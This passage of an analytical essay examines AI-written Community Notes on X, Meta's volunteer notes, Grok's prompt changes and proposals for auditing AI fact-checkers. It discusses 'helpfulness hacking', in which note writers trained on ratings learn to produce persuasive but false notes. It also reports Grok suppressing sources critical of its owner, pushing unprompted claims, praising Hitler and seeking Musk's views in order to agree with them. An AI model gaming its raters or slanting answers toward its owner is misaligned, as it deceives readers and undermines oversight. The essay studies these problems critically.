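X then built an interface through which outside developers can run AI writers. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the platform's own team, describes how it works. Human contributors can write notes on any post, but AI writers choose from lists of posts that users have questioned, for example by requesting a note or by asking X's chatbot, Grok, whether the post is true. The shortest list contains the roughly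 430 posts a day with the strongest demand. The longest has about 24,000 and is open only to writers with a good record.

A new AI writer has to pass three automated tests on its latest 50 notes before raters see any of its work. At least 95% of the notes must have working links, and at least 98% must pass a check for abuse. For the third test, a small language model trained on past ratings scores how well each note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion, and enough of the scores must match those of notes that people found helpful. None of these tests establishes whether a note is true or whether the linked pages support it. By June 2026, 65 accounts had started the tests and 32 of them had published notes.

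After admission, a quota limits how many notes the writer can submit. It depends mainly on the writer's *hit rate*:

hit rate = (notes rated helpful − notes rated unhelpful) / all notes

X's published formula limits how many notes an AI writer can submit each day based on its hit rate, which is the percentage of its notes rated helpful minus the percentage rated unhelpful. The calculation leaves out some notes with very few ratings. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. Among human notes with enough ratings to count, 10.4% end up helpful and 9.0% unhelpful, a hit rate of 1.4%. An AI writer with that record could submit only five notes a day, so AI writers need a much higher hit rate than people have to submit notes in large numbers.

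### AI and human notes on the same posts

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI note writer on X for three months from November 2025. One model searched the web and X for evidence, and another decided whether the post needed a note and wrote it. The system skipped 36% of the posts it retrieved, usually because it judged that people were unlikely to find them misleading. It published 1,614 notes, which Li and Bakker compared with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

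Raters in the political centre gave human notes an average of about 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, and gave AI notes about 0.10 more. The advantage was nearly the same among left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes did better across the political spectrum. The averages for the three groups support this, though only barely on the right. Their fitted equation also implies that strongly right-leaning raters preferred human notes, but this is uncertain because it depends on the assumed shape of the curve and relatively few raters may hold views that extreme.

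Even so, X displayed only 13.1% of the AI notes, compared with 18.0% of the human ones. Timing probably explains much of the gap. An AI writer couldn't respond until enough users had flagged a post, whereas people could write as soon as they saw it. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI's. Earlier notes collect more ratings, and the median was 51 ratings for human notes and 22 for AI notes. The algorithm pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero.

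To reduce this problem, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes then scored slightly higher on average (0.21 against 0.18), but the difference in how many notes would have been displayed was not statistically significant. The advantage also looks modest when the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post. The two ratings were equal in 71% of these comparisons, while the AI note was rated higher in 15.8% and the human note in 13.2%.

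When ticking reasons for their ratings, raters credited AI notes with good sources and neutral language more often than human notes. But raters who had reservations about a note called AI notes incorrect about as often as human ones (24.0% for AI notes and 22.6% for human notes), and were more likely to say that an AI note was not needed (36.6% and 25.7%).

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the think tank R Street, covers 31,464 notes by 24 AI accounts between September 2025 and March 2026. It gives examples of unneeded notes. One correctly explained where a meme character came from, under a post that was only a joke. Another corrected a public figure's location when the post was about what people had said at a conference. Like the objection to the council's water tests, these notes were accurate but gave readers nothing they needed. On Community Notes, raters can stop such notes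 before other readers see them.

R Street found the opposite for display rates, with X displaying 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes. The two studies are compatible because R Street compared all notes on all posts. AI writers work from lists of posts on which users want a note, while people also write about obscure posts that few others will rate. Much of R Street's gap may therefore come from the choice of posts. Li and Bakker's comparison is better evidence about the writing itself, though it covers only one AI writer.

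### From a few bots to half of all displayed notes

The number of AI-written notes grew very quickly. In an early count by the Tow Center, a journalism research group, eight AI accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes that the public saw each day, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review*. By May 2026, Indicator reported that eight bots wrote half of X's Community Notes. It added that the bots' languages and topics reflected how their operators had set them up.

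Miller and colleagues report that a single system, X's own Community Writer, produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed notes in June 2026. Its notes received 55% of all views of displayed notes. X therefore controls both the largest writer and the rules that govern it. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) says the six dominant AI writers all belong to X.

Among posts with at least one helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% had notes only from people. Miller and colleagues infer that human contributors saw the AI notes and felt no need to write their own. This is plausible, but people might have written notes on those posts if the AI hadn't, since the Community Writer's note came first on 60% of the posts where it and another writer both proposed notes.

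The total number of displayed notes is a better measure of what AI adds. It was 86% higher in September 2026 than just before the interface opened. If the Community Writer still produced 52% of displayed notes, all other writers together produced about 89 for every 100 displayed before the interface opened. By this rough estimate, most AI notes were additional, but some replaced notes people would have written. Other changes at X may also have affected the total.

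People still cover some subjects better. Miller and colleagues say that human notes often do well on fast-moving topics and topics that need a nuanced understanding of the situation. Li and Bakker's AI writer had the largest advantage on health claims and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are plentiful, and little or none on posts about AI-generated content. AI writers also depend on other people's research. R Street found that they often cited news agencies and fact-checking organisations such as Reuters, Snopes and PolitiFact. DiResta warns that many websites try to keep bots out. An AI writer that can't open the best source has to use a worse one or not write a note.

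### What a note does to the spread of a post

Twitter's researchers measured the effect of notes in 2022 by randomly choosing which users saw them. People who saw a note were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost the post. Later research tracked the overall spread of posts and found larger effects. Miller and colleagues cite Slaughter and colleagues, who found 46% fewer reposts after a note appeared, and Chuai and colleagues, who found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post. The effect on overall spread should be larger because a person who doesn't repost something also prevents reposts by their followers.

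In another study, however, Chuai and colleagues examined the programme's public roll-out and found no significant reduction in engagement with misleading posts. Both of their results could be right if notes work well once they appear, but most appear too late, or on too few posts, to change total engagement.

Delay greatly reduces the benefit, because a note can prevent only the reposts that haven't happened yet:

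overall reduction = reduction after the note × share of reposts still to come

Slaughter and colleagues estimate that a note reduces later reposts by 46%. At that rate, a note that appears after half of the expected reposts prevents 23% of the total, and one that appears after 80% prevents only 9%.

Miller and colleagues report that half of the posts on the longest list were at least three hours old when AI writers received them, and R Street found that the median AI note then took six hours to get a verdict. One in ten of the notes that got a verdict took nearly two days. Most of the delay comes from waiting for people to rate the notes, so writing them faster removes only part of it.

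Late notes also miss people who have already read the post and moved on, unless X contacts them. *X will DM users about Community Notes updates* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, X's owner, announced in July 2026 that X would send users direct messages about notes, but that X already appeared to be doing this.

Fewer reposts don't show that readers checked the note or even believed it, because some may not want to share a post with a public correction under it. In a survey, Wojcik and colleagues found that people who saw a note were about 26% less likely to agree with the post's main claim, with a similar effect for Democrats and Republicans. But they found no significant effect on whether people thought the post was accurate. They suspect that people accepted the correction yet still thought the post expressed a larger truth. A resident could likewise accept that the £2 million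 came from a land sale and still think that closing pools saves money.

All the posts in this survey were potentially misleading, so it couldn't test whether notes help people tell misleading posts from accurate ones. Both the survey and the research on spread used notes written by people. AI notes probably have similar effects, since they have the same format and often better sources. However, Li and Bakker found that AI notes were longer and harder to read.

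### Notes that nobody rates

Most notes never get a verdict. In R Street's data, 71.5% of AI notes and 79.5% of human notes were still waiting for more ratings. Some had plenty of ratings, but mostly from one political side, and a filter for polarised notes held them back. Many others had too few ratings for a verdict. A note effectively needs at least ten ratings before X will display it, and in June 2026, 54% of undecided notes had fewer.

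R Street estimates that nearly 6,200 of the 7,040 AI notes with too few ratings would have been displayed if enough people had rated them. This assumes that each writer's notes with too few ratings are as good as the ones that received a verdict. The estimate is probably too high, since people may skip notes that correct jokes or trivial errors.

As AI output has grown, a smaller share of it has reached readers. In four weeks in June 2026, the Community Writer proposed notes on nearly 39,000 posts, more than the 31,464 notes that R Street's 24 AI accounts wrote in seven months. About 9% of those 39,000 posts ended up displaying one of the system's notes, half the 18% that R Street reported for AI notes. The Community Writer works through much longer lists of less obviously misleading posts, so a lower share was likely anyway. Still, the drop suggests that extra drafts bring diminishing returns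 while volunteers do the rating.

The Community Writer saves raters' time by predicting which posts will attract a successful note and skipping most of the others. It also monitors ratings and deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three or four ratings. As a result, it used 22% of all ratings to produce 52% of displayed notes. But this means three raters can get a correct but unpopular note deleted before anyone else considers it.

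X has also let people improve AI drafts instead of only judging them. Since February 2026, its Collaborative Notes feature has had Grok write a first version and revise it in response to contributors' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 19,146 versions written up to early May. Grok was most likely to adopt suggestions that corrected facts, added context or questioned a source, and the notes generally improved. They improved most when someone had challenged the draft's main claim, although that finding comes from only 285 revisions.

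X displayed collaborative notes less often than notes written by people or AI alone, largely because too few people rated them. The collaborative notes mostly covered posts that had attracted no other notes, so low public interest may have contributed. Feedback improved the critic's writing, but each new version needed new ratings.

### Writers trained to win ratings

The bridging algorithm measures whether people with different viewpoints find a note helpful, not whether it is true. A true note can fail because one side refuses to accept it. DiResta, who built an AI note writer for the 2026 American midterm elections, says that consensus has its limits and describes claims of rigged elections as an article of faith for many Trump supporters. Requiring agreement removes errors that appeal to only one side, but a false note can still succeed if both sides share the misconception.

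Some evidence suggests that displayed notes are accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Allen and colleagues in which 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely correct. But those notes were written before AI systems could write them, and vaccines are an unusually well-documented subject. Li and Bakker, R Street, and Miller and colleagues all judged AI notes mainly by their ratings, so we can't tell from their results whether AI notes are as accurate.

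The difference matters more once developers train AI writers on the ratings. Li and colleagues proposed such training in 2025. A model would predict how people with various viewpoints would rate a draft and combine the predictions into an expected quality score, which the writer would learn to raise. They warned that the writer might learn "helpfulness hacking", producing notes that seem neutral and well supported but are wrong. Stronger models would make this worse because they can assemble credible-looking evidence for almost any claim.

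The Community Writer already uses ratings at several stages. One of its two writing models is a version of Grok trained on what people previously found helpful. Each model drafts up to three notes, and the system keeps the one scored highest by the small model from the admission test, which was trained on ratings. Another model, also customised on Community Notes data, then rejects drafts that it predicts raters will dislike. The quota also rewards notes that raters find helpful.

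Suppose a writer drafts 1,000 notes, of which 900 are accurate. At first, raters approve 10% of the accurate notes and 2% of the inaccurate ones, so 92 notes appear and 98% of them are accurate. Training on ratings then makes the writer so convincing that raters approve 20% of both kinds. Now 200 notes appear, and only 90% of them are accurate. The share of drafts displayed has more than doubled and the writer has earned a larger quota, but the number of false notes displayed has risen from 2 to 20.

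This case is hypothetical, and no published evidence shows it has happened on X. It resembles a result at Google DeepMind, where a model trained to please a weaker judge learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Note writers face obstacles that the DeepMind model didn't. They have to satisfy many people with different viewpoints, include a link, and compete with notes by other writers. The Community Writer also has a filter that compares screenshots of the cited pages with the images in a post, which can catch a source that doesn't support the note.

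Training on ratings may also make notes more alike. Li and colleagues worry that AI writers will settle on a bland style that offends nobody. AI writers could also learn to avoid subjects on which the truth divides people, since notes on them rarely succeed and failed notes reduce a writer's quota. Readers might then see excellent notes about recycled photographs but none about the disputed claims that a campaign most wants them to believe.

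Li and colleagues suggest giving raters an AI debate about each note, with one system attacking its sources and reasoning and another defending them. The debate experiments suggest this could help raters who lack the relevant facts, although each rating would take longer and ratings are already scarce. A less demanding safeguard would be to have independent experts check a random sample of displayed AI notes every month. If the notes' ratings kept rising while their accuracy fell, the AI writers would be learning to persuade the raters.

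## Who controls the critic: the record of platforms, laws and proposals

Independent experts can sample a platform's notes only if the platform publishes them. Auditors' access is one of several decisions that give control over a critic. The others are which claims it examines, who or what writes the critiques, what the writer is trained or paid to achieve, who rates the critiques, what threshold they must meet to be shown, and who can appeal. A company can hand over one of these decisions and still steer the critic through the others.

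The table applies this list to professional fact-checkers paid by a platform, X's crowd-rated notes with AI writers, and Grok, the chatbot that X's users can question directly.

| Decision | Paid fact-checkers | Crowd-rated notes on X | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which claims to examine | Fact-checkers | Users who request notes, then the writers | Whoever asks |
| Who writes | Journalists | Volunteers and AI writers, the largest of which X owns | The company's model |
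| What the writer aims for | Professional standards and a renewed contract | "Helpful" ratings | Whatever its training and instructions favour |
| Who rates the result | Editors | Volunteers | Nobody, before the answer appears |
| Threshold for display | An editor's judgement | A formula that X sets and publishes | None |
| Appeal | To the fact-checker | Further ratings | Asking again |
| Audit | Anyone can read the articles | Anyone can download notes, ratings and code | Anyone can read public replies, but not inspect the model |

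The platform also has the power to end the whole arrangement, which Meta did in 2025.

### Meta replaces its fact-checkers

In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, announced that volunteers' notes would replace the outside organisations it paid to check posts in the United States. In a statement quoted by ThePrint, Meta argued that experts' biases had affected what they chose to check, and that the programme "too often became a tool to censor". XYZ's *Meta’s fact-checking U-turn* reports that the American partnership ended that April, and that a network of European fact-checkers strongly criticised Meta for equating their work with censorship.

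Meta says on its *Community Notes* page, updated in September 2026, that contributors, not Meta, decide which notes to write and how to rate them, but Meta wrote the rules. Notes can't appear on advertisements, so a campaign can pay to spread a false claim in an ad without getting a note. A note doesn't reduce a post's reach. The post's author can ask other contributors to review the note, which stays up while they decide.

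The change also affected which claims get an answer. Indicator looked at posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% of those on Instagram carried a note, compared with 20.5% on X. Posts without a note included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud. Meta replied that it now labels twice as many posts a day as it did under the old programme.

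Both can be true, because volunteers may be correcting different posts. The comparison shows that notes haven't replaced AFP's work, but it can't show that the volunteers' choices are worse overall, because AFP picked the claims.

Meta also asked the Oversight Board, a body it set up to review its content decisions, which countries to leave out when it expands the programme. The Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* advises against starting in countries with repressive governments, armed conflicts or a history of organised disinformation. Contributors there might face retaliation, and networks of coordinated accounts might manipulate the ratings. The Board also warns that an algorithm designed for a society with one main division may publish notes that majority groups agree on but that mislead people about a minority.

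In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries, including Nicaragua, whose government has jailed and exiled its critics. Meta is not yet publishing notes in any of them, so it could still follow the Board's advice. If the tests go well, it plans to end fact-checking in those countries too.

Outsiders can't yet check how well the American programme works. Meta gave the Board only summary figures, in confidence, and said it planned to release data comparable to X's. On its September page, Meta says it is still working out how best to share information.

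### X's note writer and X's rules

X is much more open. Its owner is Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, which also makes Grok. The company's Community Writer produces about half of the notes X displays and must meet the same quotas as outside writers. Miller and colleagues released its code and prompts under a licence that lets anyone reuse them.

Miller and colleagues don't, however, mention releasing the weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) of their customised Grok models. Without the weights, outsiders can look for patterns in the published notes but can't rerun the note writer to test whether, for example, it tends to skip one politician's posts.

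X also forbids outside developers to use its interface or content to train or fine-tune a foundation or frontier model, but one of the models in its own Community Writer is a version of Grok trained on Community Notes data. Competitors may therefore find the Community Writer hard to match, however good their research is.

X also controls which verdicts readers can see in a note. Contributors may write that a post is *not* misleading, but X never shows such notes to ordinary readers. Wack and Warren's *Fact-check?* (2026) examined what this rule excludes, using 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 in which users asked Grok to check a post. Grok gave 19,042 main posts a verdict of either true or false, and 51.4% of those verdicts were "true". Contributors had written 2,981 notes confirming posts that users had questioned, and X displayed none of them.

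These are Grok's verdicts, so the true share is uncertain, but a second AI system, Perplexity, gave the same verdict on about four in five of a sample of them. X has a reason for its rule, since raters often said that a confirmed post didn't need a note. But the rule allows notes that cast doubt on a post and not notes that confirm one, which makes them less useful against a persuader who wants people to distrust an accurate report.

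Grok can confirm a claim, and Wack and Warren counted about thirty Grok answers for every questioned post with a displayed note. But only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Most of the others referred vaguely to reports or searches, so readers had little to check.

### Changes to Grok's instructions

Grok's answers appear without volunteers rating them first, so a change to its instructions can affect readers immediately. In February 2025, Grok briefly suppressed sources saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025), an xAI co-founder blamed this on an employee who had changed the prompt without approval.

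In May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduces, xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change at about 3:15 am on 14 May that directed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and monitor its answers 24 hours a day.

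Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed an update on 7 July that restored old instructions and stayed live for 16 hours. The instructions told Grok not to fear offending "people who are politically correct" and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so it repeated the views of extremists who wrote to it.

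The programmer Simon Willison reported in July 2025 that the line about political correctness was missing from the prompts xAI had published, so anyone auditing the published version would have missed it. He attributed the gap to xAI updating the public copy by hand and recommended automatic publication.

Instructions are also only part of what determines a model's answers. The newly released Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering a controversial question. xAI explained that the model, when asked for its opinion, had looked for its maker's views to agree with them. The company then added an instruction to reason independently. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces another of Grok 4's instructions, which allows it to ignore demands for a partisan answer and pursue a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint", but people can't predict from that instruction how Grok will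 answer a question about a particular tax.

Testing the answers is more informative. The *New York Times* asked Grok 41 political questions from a survey, using Grok's past prompts, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By 11 July 2025, xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, mostly on government and the economy, and about a third to the left, mostly on social issues (FlowingData, 2025). Digital Watch's *Musk’s influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate* reports that later changes brought Grok closer to neutral.

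Users noticed the praise for Hitler within hours, but a gradual shift on economic policy is much harder to see in single replies. The newspaper could measure the shift partly because xAI had published its old prompts, so even incomplete disclosure was useful.

Wack and Warren cite a study by Renault and colleagues in which an earlier version of Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker on 57.9% of posts, nearly as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%). A critic that does well on average can still give poor answers on the few subjects its owner cares about most.

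### What the law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X, Facebook and Instagram. Each year they must assess the systemic risks their services create, including those to elections, public health and freedom of expression, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. They must also pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. The act doesn't require platforms to employ fact-checkers or provide any other critic, but they must assess the risks before introducing a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. This requirement would probably apply if Meta replaced its European fact-checkers with notes.

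Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested this kind of disclosure, it made no difference to persuasion. The article also requires publishers to disclose when an AI wrote text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless people have reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

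AI-written notes on X fit this exception awkwardly. Volunteers review them, but X says no central authority chooses which ones appear, so it is unclear who would hold editorial responsibility. X labels these notes as AI-generated on the rating form and on each note's own page.

Neither law gives readers a right to see a critic's instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisements to name their sponsor and, if they use personal data, to explain how their audience was chosen. Those rules don't cover chatbots. Similar rules for critics could require the owner to state who pays for the critic, which claims it covers and which subjects it is instructed to avoid.

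The US government regards much of the European approach as censorship. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Later that month the State Department barred five people from entering the US, accusing them of pressing American platforms to suppress opinions. They were four campaigners and Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the act.

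The charge of censorship is strongest when a critic's verdict leads a platform to remove a post or show it to fewer people. It is weak against a note that leaves the post in place, and weaker still against a duty to let researchers see data. But it can't be dismissed, because a government that decides what counts as a systemic risk influences which claims platforms worry about.

### Letting readers choose their critic

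If readers could pick their own critic, neither a platform nor a government would have to choose one for everybody. The danger is that people will pick one that agrees with them. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, tested partisan critics in two experiments with 705 Americans. They built a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of a chatbot by giving each a political persona and restricting its searches to news outlets on its own side. In one experiment, 412 people used both versions, and in the other, 293 people chose one.

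Participants rated how far they trusted political headlines, discussed them with the chatbot and rated them again. Trust in false headlines fell and trust in true ones rose, even when the chatbot's politics opposed the participant's. The chatbot's politics made no difference to how well it reduced trust in false headlines, but a chatbot from the opposing side raised trust slightly less in true headlines that favoured that side.

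People can therefore learn from a critic they would not have chosen. But trust also changed when the chatbot was wrong or could not reach a verdict, so it can also mislead people. For readers choosing a critic, its record of accuracy should matter more than whether it shares their politics.

The experiment probably understates the danger of choosing a partisan critic. Both versions had to give a clear verdict and cite at least three sources, including fact-checking organisations where possible, and the researchers chose the headlines. A commercial critic without those rules could please its users by not criticising their side. Users might also never ask it to check claims they already like.

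There is some evidence that people's choice of AI critic already differs by party. According to Wack and Warren, Renault and colleagues found that people who asked Grok to check posts leaned Republican and those who asked Perplexity leaned Democratic. They may have been looking for agreement, or they may just have used the assistant they knew. Either way, people who ask different assistants about the same post may get different accounts of it.

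### Competing critics, independent critics and audits

Showing every reader more than one critic would make selective silence easier to notice. If the council's critic doesn't address the £2 million claim, a newspaper's critic can mention the land sale. Readers can also use disagreements between critics to see where checking is most worthwhile. Perplexity's and Grok's verdicts differed in roughly one case in five or six in the sample, and a reader who checked only those would save a lot of time.

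Agreement between critics is less informative if they learned from the same text and search the same websites, because they will then tend to share mistakes, as similar judges do. Also, on a platform, the owner of the first critic usually decides whether a rival critic can appear beside the post.

An independent organisation could run a critic instead. In comments to the Oversight Board, European fact-checkers proposed a "fast lane" in Meta's programme that would publish certified fact-checkers' notes automatically or give their ratings more weight. That would reduce delays but restore much of the influence that Meta said it wanted to take from experts.

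Public funding would make a critic less dependent on platforms but more dependent on politicians. For example, a town council shouldn't run the only critic that comments on whether to close the town's pool. Whoever pays, the funding has to be hard to withdraw when the critic becomes inconvenient. Meta's American fact-checkers lost their contracts when the company changed its policy. The Board cites reports that fact-checkers elsewhere kept their contracts for 2026, but with less funding.

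Testing other people's critics costs less than building one. Auditors could collect false claims from each political side, matched for difficulty, add some true ones, and count how often the critic objects. Suppose it objects to 80% of the opposition's false claims but only 40% of the mayor's, and to 20% of true claims from either side. If a reader initially thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true and the critic doesn't object, the reader should raise that to 80% for an opposition claim but only to about 57% for one of the mayor's. An audit that looked only at published objections could miss this bias, because it would leave out the mayor's false claims that the critic didn't challenge.

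### Lasting trust in an undeserving critic

Audits may come too late if people have already settled on a critic. *AI for AI for Epistemics*, by the research organisation Forethought, calls this danger *trust lock-in*. People adopt tools they trust, and they trust tools that many others use. A popular critic can then praise itself and disparage its competitors when users ask which critic to believe. Somebody with an agenda could build such a tool deliberately, but Forethought thinks lock-in may be more likely to happen because a mediocre tool arrives first.

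Forethought expects the risk to grow as AI systems do more of the work of building software. A good misinformation tracker now needs editorial judgement and expertise, which responsible organisations tend to have more of. If enough spending on computing can replace these, irresponsible organisations will be able to build an impressive critic too.

Grok's record is weak evidence for lock-in. Wack and Warren's 10% sample implies that users asked Grok to check posts roughly 480,000 times in the first two months of 2026, half a year after the "MechaHitler" episode. But Grok is built into X and answers within seconds, so people may keep using it for convenience. Meta's fact-checkers are a counterexample, since years of use did not protect them once the platform's owner wanted something else. Lock-in may therefore depend less on readers' trust than on who controls the default.

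Refusing to build critics would not remove the danger. As Forethought points out, if everyone who worries about lock-in holds back, the first tool will come from somebody who doesn't. Forethought wants open systems with records that outsiders can inspect when people dispute whether a tool deserves trust. It also suggests that organisations with good incentives but little money should focus on public evaluations.

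In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Google researchers Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue that an AI people rely on for knowledge needs three properties. It must be demonstrably competent in the subject, including at identifying expert consensus despite a noisy minority. Its claims must be falsifiable, meaning it lays out its evidence and reasoning so others can show it to be wrong, and states what would change its conclusion. It must also behave honestly, admit the limits of its knowledge and revise its views.

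They would support these properties with secure digital credentials that identify each AI system and its owner, and with logs of how systems exchange information. When two trusted systems disagreed, a third could examine their logs and decide between them. Libraries and universities would maintain "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of reliable material for checking claims. Readers could choose among competing models in a marketplace with clear labels and independent tests.

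Marchal and colleagues raise several objections themselves. Readers may ignore a long explanation, or trust a system more just because it offers one. Models' stated reasons don't always match how they reached an answer, so an audit trail can be plausible but wrong. The credentials work only if most large developers adopt them, and they show who produced a claim, not whether it is true. Many people may prefer a critic that doesn't challenge them, and companies that earn money by keeping users have a reason to supply one.

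Somebody also has to choose and check the third system that settles disputes. Forethought describes a similar regress when AI systems judge other AI systems, in which small errors in the first could grow at each step. The proposal also comes from a company that builds the kind of system it describes, which is a good reason for somebody else to run the tests, though it doesn't make the standards wrong.
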